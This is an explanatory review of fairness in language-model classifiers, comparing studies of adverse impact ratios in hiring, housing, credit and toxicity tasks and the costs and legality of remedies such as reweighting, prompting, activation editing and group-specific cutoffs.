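In a study of services for homeless people, fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy but also increased the disparities. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, used records of 471 clients of a street outreach nonprofit. The task was to predict the best housing each client reached by 2021, on a four-level scale from remaining on the street to permanent supportive housing. The researchers tested Llama models with 17 and 70 billion parameters, with and without summaries of outreach workers' notes, and fine-tuned the larger one.

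Lee and colleagues measured how far the rates for each racial group (White, Black and other) and each gender were from the overall rate. The first measure in the table uses the share of a group that the model assigned to a housing level. The other two use the true positive rate for a level, which is the share of people reaching that level whom the model classified correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Largest deviation in predicted rates | Average deviation in true positive rates | Largest deviation in true positive rates |
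|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, zero-shot | 23.2% | 7.9 points | 1.2 points | 11.2 points |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 11.0 points | 7.1 points | 20.9 points |
| Llama 70B with notes, zero-shot | 30.8% | 9.2 points | 3.9 points | 10.9 points |
| Llama 70B with notes, fine-tuned | 68.6% | 8.1 points | 2.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Random forest, no notes | 61.2% | 14.7 points | 7.1 points | 17.4 points |

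These figures can't be converted into AIRs because the study reports deviations instead of selection rates. An analyst would also have to decide which of the four outcomes count as favourable, and counting only permanent housing could give a different ratio from counting shelters as well.

Without the notes, fine-tuning widened the deviations on all three measures. The untuned models had often predicted the same middle outcome, shelter or transitional housing, so their predictions could differ little between groups. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to the data, which contained about four men for every woman. The random forest result supports this explanation, because that model had no pre-training but had the same average deviation in true positive rates as the fine-tuned model. This favours the version of the task-data view in which a model learns less about the smaller group.

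With the notes, the fine-tuned model's deviations were smaller than the zero-shot model's. Lee and colleagues conclude that text can help a language model reduce disparities that arise in tabular data. That may be true, but the random forest never received the notes in any form, so its results don't show whether the benefit came from the language model or from the extra information. The test set is also very small. It contains 15% of clients, or about 71 people, of whom perhaps 14 would be women. Those women are divided among four outcomes, so each rate for women is based on only a few people.

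The model was still sensitive to its prompt after fine-tuning, and one addition to the prompt changed the results more than fine-tuning had. When the researchers told the fine-tuned model with notes that the most useful predictor was the best housing a client had reached before 2019, accuracy stayed at 68.6%, but the largest deviation in true positive rates rose from 9.7 points to 47.0. They suggest that the cue made the model rely too heavily on a record shaped by unequal access to housing. Without notes, the same cue reduced the largest deviation from 20.9 points to 15.7.

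An earlier case is CALM, the 2023 credit-scoring model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama 2. In its German credit training data, foreign workers received favourable labels at 0.75 times the rate of other applicants. After fine-tuning, foreign workers with good credit labels were 25 percentage points less likely to receive a favourable prediction than other applicants with good labels. The published average of the gaps for good and bad labels implies that foreign workers with bad labels were also about 16 points less likely to receive a favourable prediction than other applicants with bad labels.

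Feng and colleagues conclude that CALM learned this bias from the data. The direction of the bias is consistent with the data, but unequal base rates alone don't produce unequal error rates. CALM must also have used foreign status, or something associated with it, to judge individuals. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 favoured foreign workers with good labels by 29 points, so the disadvantage was not common to all language models. But there are no bias results for Llama 2 before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning created, increased or reduced the disparity. CALM was also only 56.5% accurate on this dataset. Its results are therefore tentative evidence for the task-data view.

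### A vendor's trained model against untuned ones

The clearest published AIRs for real job applicants come from a comparison that involved no fine-tuning of language models. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), written by four employees of the hiring-software company Eightfold, compares the company's own product, Match Score, with nine general-purpose models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Eightfold trained Match Score, a supervised model, on earlier hiring data. The other models received only a prompt, with instructions to ignore race and gender. Every model received résumés without names or locations.

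Match Score's lowest ratio for any racial group was 0.957. The best general-purpose model, DeepSeek R1, had a lowest ratio of 0.809, and the other eight were below 0.8. All ten models passed on gender, but all nine general-purpose models failed for at least one combination of race and gender. Match Score also ranked successful candidates above unsuccessful ones 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general-purpose model.

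The study counted candidates as selected if they scored at or above the model's median. The table gives selection rates for five of the seven racial groups. The last row is calculated from those rates.

| | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Native American | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |
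| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Lowest AIR, most-selected group as reference | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Lowest ratio, White candidates as reference | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Both general-purpose models failed because they selected Asian candidates much more often than everyone else. With White candidates as the reference group, both would pass. GPT-4o's failure is also uncertain, since the published interval around its ratio runs from about 0.70 to 0.85.

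The Eightfold researchers attribute the disparities to bias inside the language models and say noise can't explain them. But the sample pools many kinds of jobs, and Asian candidates may have applied more often for jobs that matched their résumés. The study does not report the share of successful candidates in each group, so readers can't compare the models' ratios with the ratio in the labels. They also can't tell whether Match Score's near-parity reflects the real outcomes or corrects a disparity in them.

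The comparison also doesn't show that training on hiring data makes a model fairer. Eightfold built safeguards against bias into Match Score, which could explain its higher ratios. The company also chose the data, prompt and cutoff for the comparison, in which its own product did best. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they made their decisions, its measured accuracy would be too high. The results are useful evidence that untuned models can fail on real applicants, but they don't show what fine-tuning those models would have done.

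### What would isolate the effect of generation

None of these studies shows that generating an answer, rather than classifying in some other way, lowers the AIR. GPT-3.5 generates text both before and after fine-tuning, so comparing the two versions doesn't test this. Comparing GPT-3.5 with a random forest doesn't isolate the effect of generation either, because the two also differ in size, pre-training, alignment and the form of their input.

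A researcher's choice of input format can by itself change both the accuracy and the apparent fairness of a language model, while the conventional classifier it is compared with stays the same. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten language models loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several formats, from lists of fields to ordinary sentences. Two of the more sentence-like formats gave better predictions but wider gender disparities. In the default format, a list of fields and values, none of the language models outperformed logistic regression. That includes two models fine-tuned for finance, though not on these loan records.

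Model size doesn't explain the results in any simple way either. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, much stronger models did not have smaller zero-shot gaps by sex on the income task. The gap was 26 points for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, 29 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45 for DeepSeek-V3.2. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) found no general relationship between size and group fairness in models fine-tuned to detect toxic text. It also found that models chosen only for their accuracy varied widely in fairness, which is a reason to distrust conclusions from a single fine-tuned model.

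Comparisons between generative and encoder classifiers have similar problems. *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) used the same datasets for both, but prompted the generative models with examples and fine-tuned the BERT-style encoders. Any difference between them could come from either the fine-tuning or the architecture.

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) offers a better starting point because it provides pairs of encoders and text-generating models trained with the same recipe. It also includes a case study of gender bias. Researchers could fine-tune both models in a pair on the same applications and compare their AIRs at the same overall selection rate. Even then, the two models would differ in both how they read text and how they answer.

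The most direct test would fine-tune two copies of the same generative model on the same applications and labels, one to answer "Yes" or "No" and the other with an added output layer. Researchers would repeat the training with several random seeds and set each copy's cutoff so that both select the same total number of people. If the copy that answers in words consistently had the lower AIR, the difference would have to come from using answer words.

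## Which interventions raise the ratio, and what they cost

A developer whose classifier fails can change the training data, the applications, the prompt or training objective, the model's internal vectors, or the decisions. Each remedy acts on one suspected cause of the disparity, so its results also help test that explanation. Adjusting the decisions affects the AIR most directly, but some ways of doing this are probably illegal in US hiring. None of the studies below reports the AIR before and after a remedy for a generative classifier fine-tuned on job applications. Most of the numbers are for conventional models or other measures of fairness.

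### Changing the training data

If a classifier fails because its labels favour one group, evening out the labels should raise its ratio. Reweighting, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* credits to Kamiran and Calders (2012), does this without editing any record. The developer multiplies each example's contribution to the training error by

weight = (people in the group × people with the label) ÷ (all people × people in the group with that label)

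Suppose 300 of 600 people in group A and 140 of 400 in group B have favourable labels, so the labels' AIR is 0.70. A favourable example from group B gets a weight of (400 × 440) ÷ (1,000 × 140) = 1.26, and an unfavourable one gets 0.86. In group A, favourable examples get 0.88 and unfavourable ones get 1.12. Favourable examples then make up 44% of the total weight in each group. Oversampling has a similar effect, because an example that appears twice in the data counts twice.

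Neither method changes anyone's label, so a model flexible enough to match every label would still select 50% of group A and 35% of group B, whatever the weights. The gains should therefore be smaller for models that fit their training data closely, as large fine-tuned models can.

In the 2023 study of one organisation's screening decisions, Hickman and colleagues tested oversampling on 9,702 conventional models. They duplicated the records of successful Black and Hispanic applicants in the training data until these groups' pass rates reached a chosen ratio to the White rate. The table gives the average AIR for non-White applicants, with accuracy in brackets, when each model selected half of the test applicants.

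| Training labels | Questionnaires | Interview transcripts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 (56.8%) | 0.84 (62.5%) | 0.78 (63.3%) |
| Equal pass rates | 0.77 (56.0%) | 0.85 (62.7%) | 0.80 (62.8%) |
| Black and Hispanic rates 40% higher than White | 0.85 (54.4%) | 0.89 (61.1%) | 0.85 (61.3%) |

These averages include many weak models, which tend to have higher ratios. An employer would more likely choose the most accurate model, which used both kinds of input. Its AIR was 0.72 for Black applicants and 0.61 for Hispanic applicants. Equalising the training labels raised these only to 0.75 and 0.65, and lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 69.3%. Even when the labels favoured minority applicants by 40%, the model's AIR for non-White applicants reached only about 0.79, and accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the original labels. Generating synthetic applicants instead of copying real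 ones made little difference.

Equal pass rates in training did not bring the AIR close to 1, so the labels' ratio did not by itself determine the model's ratio. The groups' interview answers and questionnaire scores still differed, and the models still associated those differences with success. This result supports what the task-data view says about qualifications and proxies more than what it says about unequal labels. The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because accuracy here means agreement with the organisation's original decisions, and the data contained no measure of job performance. Some of the loss could have occurred because the models reproduced less of the recruiters' bias.

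Proxy scrubbing changes the features instead. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, the April 2026 comparison, applied three methods to the training data before fine-tuning. LTDD uses linear regression to find the part of each feature that tracks group membership, then removes that part. If men in a dataset work six more hours a week than women on average, a simple version would subtract that difference. Correlation tuning adjusts the data to weaken the link between group and outcome, and FairMask alters the recorded group membership.

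Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the three methods reduced the gap in selection rates by an average of 41% for GPT-4o-mini and 40% for Qwen2.5 7B, while accuracy fell by only about 2%. The individual results for GPT-4o-mini vary much more than these averages. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall and is averaged over the two classes, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Training data | Income, sex: F1 | Income, sex: gap | Reoffending, race: F1 | Reoffending, race: gap |
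|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.81 | 16.8 | 0.67 | 43.2 |
| Correlation tuning | 0.82 | 16.1 | 0.66 | 11.7 |
| LTDD | 0.57 | 1.7 | 0.55 | 8.7 |
| FairMask | 0.80 | 13.3 | 0.67 | 20.9 |

LTDD nearly closed the gap between men's and women's selection rates on the income task, mostly because the model rarely predicted high incomes. If about a quarter of the people in the test data had high incomes, the published accuracy and recall imply that the model identified 15% of them and predicted high incomes for about 4% of everyone. With two men for every woman, a 1.7-point gap at that selection rate gives an AIR of about 0.6.

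The best result for any data remedy came from correlation tuning on the reoffending task, which removed almost three quarters of the race gap with hardly any loss in F1. Even so, the AIR would pass only if the favoured group's selection rate were at least 58.5%. The gap left after ordinary fine-tuning had looked inherited, but changing only the training data removed most of it. An inherited disparity may persist because the ordinary labels provide little training signal against it, rather than because fine-tuning is too weak to change it.

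Balancing the data can also hide a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling to equalise base rates seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures, but audit data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### Removing cues from the applications

Removing names tests whether the model reacts to explicit signs of group membership. In the Texas teaching applications, it barely changed the AIRs. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) examined the signs of group membership that remain in an anonymised résumé. They wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 versions of each. The versions had the same qualifications and no names, but their languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies varied to suggest Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian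 men or women.

Language models identified applicants' ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.92 and gender with scores of at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from applicants' languages alone, but these contained almost no information about gender. Its gender score rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 after adding activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. A filter that removes one or two obvious cues may therefore leave enough weaker ones for a model to identify an applicant's gender.

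The cues also changed outcomes. Eighteen models scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and Tan and colleagues counted how often each group's résumés received the top score for a job. Résumés suggesting Chinese men did best on average, and those suggesting Malay women did worst. The average gap between a model's best and worst group was 6.3 percentage points, and the average top-score rate was about 30%. If the two groups were equally far from that average, the ratio between them was roughly 0.81. Asking for a short explanation before the score widened the gap to 7.2 points and lowered the average rate to 24%. On the same assumption, the ratio fell to roughly 0.74. The effect differed in direction between models, so the instruction doesn't reliably help or harm.

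An employer could delete these sections of the résumé, but might lose relevant information, such as an engineer's membership in a robotics club. Qualifications probably don't explain the whole pattern, though, because the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models that Tan and colleagues tested with résumés differing only in the stated language, and none of the advertisements required a particular language. The markers were deliberately stereotypical, so the gaps show that models can be sensitive to such cues, but not how much they would discriminate among real applicants.

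### Asking for fairness and training for it

*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), a paper from Google, compares asking a model to be fair in its prompt with two forms of training. The model, a classifier built on PaLM 2 S, flagged toxic online comments. Without any remedy, its false positive rate was 89% higher for comments about Muslims, and 48% higher for comments about Jews, than for comments about Christians. The comments are grouped by whom they discuss rather than who wrote them, and the figures compare error rates, so they are not AIRs.

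Training an output layer on the model's vectors made the classifier more accurate overall but widened the two gaps to 124% and 71%. In the study of homeless services, fine-tuning without a fairness step also raised both accuracy and disparity.

The researchers tried three requests, ranging from a general one to "be as fair as possible" to the same request naming a religion. The false positive rates for comments about Muslims and Jews remained about 40% higher than for those about Christians. With the classifier that answered in words, each request either improved accuracy but left the disparity high, or reduced the disparity but lowered accuracy. This is unsurprising, since a model that judges one comment at a time has no record of how often it has flagged each group.

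A training penalty puts the missing goal into the objective:

training error = error on the labels + λ × distance between the groups' predictions

Here the distance measures how much the classifier's scores for harmless comments differ between groups, and λ sets its weight. The other method leaves the original classifier unchanged, trains a small second model, and adds its output to the classifier's log-odds. The second model is trained with a similar penalty, plus a term that keeps the combined predictions close to the original ones. Both methods use group labels in training but not when classifying a new comment.

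Both gave better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than the prompts did. With the trained output layer, the penalty generally worked better than the correction added afterwards. The paper shows these results only as curves, so it gives no figures for the gaps that remained under each method. A correction trained on PaLM 2 S also made the larger PaLM 2 L fairer, though with a greater loss in accuracy.

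More elaborate prompts can work better. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, measured the ratio of women's and men's selection rates, which is the AIR, on income, credit and health-coverage tasks. They tested four methods:

- One language model rewrites the fairness instruction up to 100 times, using the selection rates from earlier attempts as feedback.
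- Training adjusts 50 artificial prompt tokens, with a penalty on the difference between the two groups' probabilities of a favourable answer.
- The prompt includes solved cases of the same sex as the person being assessed, with a chosen share of favourable answers.
- The model looks at a batch of its own decisions and reverses some close ones to even out the rates.

The first and last methods give the model the group rates that a simple request for fairness leaves out. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that all four can improve parity while keeping overall performance high. But they chose the best prompts partly by measuring parity on the test set, so the same prompts may work less well on new people. In their sample feedback, telling the model to assign high incomes to women and men with equal probability still gave rates of 23% for women and 35% for men, a ratio of 0.66.

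Changing the solved examples also has unpredictable effects. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, 16 examples balanced by group and label cut GPT-4o-mini's sex gap on the reoffending task from 23.6 points to 1.5, with almost no change in accuracy. The same kind of balancing reduced the race gap only from 60.8 points to 55.1.

Some published methods barely change the ratio. The method proposed in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* changed the ethnicity ratio from 1.54 to 1.48, but the standard deviation across five training runs was about 0.1. A developer who trained each version only once could easily mistake a change of that size for an improvement.

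### Editing the model's internal vectors

If associations inside the model cause the disparity, removing the model's representation of the group should reduce the disparity. Karvonen and Marks first tried four written warnings against bias, which worked on simple hiring prompts, but the gaps returned when the prompt included realistic details about the company. With Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 points to 11.

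Their alternative is the edit described earlier, which moves the model's vectors to the midpoint between two groups. At each layer, they start from the difference between the groups' average vectors. They divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that a few very large entries don't dominate, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction, u. The projection of a vector v onto u is a single number that measures how far v points towards one group. The edit replaces this number with b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages:

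new v = v − (projection of v onto u − b) × u

If the groups' average projections onto u are 4 and −2, the midpoint is 1. To move a vector with a projection of 3 to that midpoint, the program subtracts 2 units along u and leaves every other direction unchanged. It does this at every token and every layer, for race and gender together. Setting the projection to zero instead left some Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

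The edit kept every hiring gap below 2.5 points but lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. In settings that had shown no bias, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points.

The results support the inheritance view only for models without fine-tuning, and they come from comparing versions of the same résumé. In a real applicant pool, removing bias could lower the AIR, because the models favoured Black and female candidates. Suppose a model selects 50% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, an AIR of 0.84, and favours Black applicants by 5 points. If the edit removes this bias by raising the White rate 2.5 points and lowering the Black rate 2.5 points, the AIR falls to 0.75. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which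 the providers of closed models don't offer.

### Adjusting the output of a finished model

A developer who can see only a closed model's answer probabilities can still build a fairer classifier on top of them. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, do this in four steps:

1. Write prompts that ask for the label and for the person's group. On an income task, the first prompt asks whether the person earns more than $50,000. Others ask which race the person is likely to be, supposing that the income is above or below that amount.
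2. Send each person's record to the model and read the probabilities of the answer options. Multiplying the probability of an income by the probability of a race given that income yields a probability for each combination.
3. Calibrate these probabilities on labelled examples with logistic regression, because the model's own estimates may be too confident or depend on the wording.
4. Use the calibrated probabilities as the only inputs to a small classifier, and train it with a fairness constraint.

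With two groups and two labels, the small classifier receives only four numbers, compared with 4,096 in the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. Xian and colleagues rely on earlier mathematical results showing that the best possible fair classifier needs only these numbers, if the probabilities are correct.

The classifier can use the probability of group membership to move the cutoff. Suppose it learns to select anyone whose chance of a favourable label is above 0.50 − 0.10 × (probability of belonging to group B). Two applicants each have a 0.46 chance of a favourable label. The first has an estimated 0.90 probability of belonging to group B, so their cutoff is 0.41 and the classifier selects them. The second has an estimated probability of 0.10, so their cutoff is 0.49 and the classifier rejects them.

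Xian and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with GPT-4o and three open models. They scored each version by the area under its accuracy-fairness curve. The method generally beat both the same predictions without a fairness step and fair classifiers trained on the open models' vectors. On the Adult income data, it performed best with fewer than about 1,000 labelled examples. With more data, its performance levelled off, and classifiers trained on the original records overtook it, followed eventually by those trained on the models' vectors. An employer with many thousands of labelled applications would probably do better with another method, if the model is open.

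Leaving out the group predictions usually made the trade-off worse. COMPAS was an exception, apparently because the model predicted race poorly from those records (66% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%). The study measured differences in rates, so its curves don't translate into AIRs.

If the developer knows each person's group, a simpler option is to set a separate cutoff for each group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that this raised a conventional model's AIR on law school data from 0.643 to 0.957. Across several datasets, the method reduced the gap between groups in 9 of 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been below 5. All five failures among the large gaps disappeared when the author either excluded very small groups or chose the cutoffs on separate data. The software randomises some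 decisions near the cutoffs, and its results varied between runs until the author fixed the random seed, so an employer would have to explain to a rejected applicant why a second run might have accepted them.

Separate cutoffs for each group can equalise selection rates whether the scores differ because of pre-training, biased labels or real qualifications, so their success is weak evidence about what caused a disparity. A better test of the decision-step view is to change the single cutoff used for everyone, or correct a label bias, and see whether the AIR recovers.

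### What it costs to reach 0.80

The tradeoff in raising the AIR depends on which additional people the classifier selects. The fine-tuned classifier selects 45% of group A and 31% of group B, an AIR of 0.69. Its error rates are the same in both groups, but the selection rates differ because the base rates are 50% and 30%. To reach 0.80 with group A's rate unchanged, it must select 36% of group B, or five more people per 100 in that group.

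Of every 100 people in group B, 30 have favourable labels, and here they count as qualified. The classifier already selects 24 of them and 7 unqualified people, so its precision in the group is 24 ÷ 31, or 77%. It rejects the other 69, of whom 6 are qualified.

If the employer picks the five at random from the 69, on average fewer than one will be qualified (5 × 6 ÷ 69 = 0.43), and precision falls to 24.4 ÷ 36, or 68%. If all five are qualified, precision rises to 29 ÷ 36, or 81%. Picking five qualified people would require information that the classifier didn't have, since it rejected them. In practice the employer would take the five with the next-highest scores, and precision would usually fall between 68% and 81%. About four of the five would have to be qualified for precision to stay at 77%.

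With either choice, the classifier also no longer satisfies equalised odds. Random additions raise the false positive rate in group B from 10% to about 17%, while group A's stays at 10%. In the best case, the true positive rate in group B rises from 80% to 97%, while group A's stays at 80%. These figures depend on the labels being correct. If past recruiters undervalued group B, more than six of the 69 random additions are qualified, and fewer of them are mistakes than it appears.

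The employer could also reach 0.80 by lowering group A's selection rate to 38.75%, which means rejecting about six more of every 100 applicants from that group. Since 40 of the 45 people selected from group A are qualified, random cuts would mostly remove qualified people, and no more people from group B would be selected. If the number of places is fixed and the groups are the same size, the employer could instead move about three places per 100 applicants in each group from group A to group B, which gives selection rates of about 42% and 34% and a ratio of 0.80.

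### Thresholds by group and the search for a better model

Lowering the cutoff for group B alone would be the easiest way to find those five people, but in US hiring it would probably be illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Hickman and colleagues conclude that using separate models for each group, or group membership as a model input, is also likely to be unlawful because it treats applicants differently by group.

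*Ricci v. DeStefano* shows that a low ratio alone does not justify treating candidates differently by race. On the New Haven fire department's exam for captain, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim, and the Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination. An employer may discard results for that reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A failing ratio does not meet that standard because it satisfies only the first step of the three-step test for disparate impact.

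The restriction affects the remedies differently. One of Cherepanova and colleagues' methods uses the applicant's group when making the decision, because it chooses solved examples according to the applicant's sex. So does a version of LTDD that subtracts different amounts from new applicants' records depending on their sex. The method for closed models uses an estimate of the group, but guessing an applicant's race before moving the cutoff is probably no safer than asking for it. Reweighting, a training penalty and the edit to internal vectors all apply the same procedure to everyone.

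*Ricci* allows employers to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that all groups have a fair chance. Hickman and colleagues therefore expect adjustments to training data to be lawful. A search for a less discriminatory model relies on the same freedom. The developer trains several versions with different random seeds, data treatments or prompts, keeps those that predict job performance about equally well, and chooses the one with the highest AIR. That model and a single cutoff then apply to every applicant. The developer uses group membership to compare models but not to make decisions about individual applicants.

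In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, fine-tuning cost an average of $8.32 and took 1.1 hours for each task and method, so a search over ten versions would cost less than $100. Such a search is legally riskier than it was, however, because the Justice Department, in its 2026 opinion, objects to employers adjusting their procedures because of racial results. A rejected applicant could make the same objection to the choice of model.

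The search can also overstate the chosen model's AIR. Suppose ten versions all have a true AIR of 0.70, and the developer tests each on a separate sample of 600 people from group A and 400 from group B. The highest measured AIR will typically be about 0.79 by chance alone. The developer therefore has to measure the chosen model again on applicants not used in the search.
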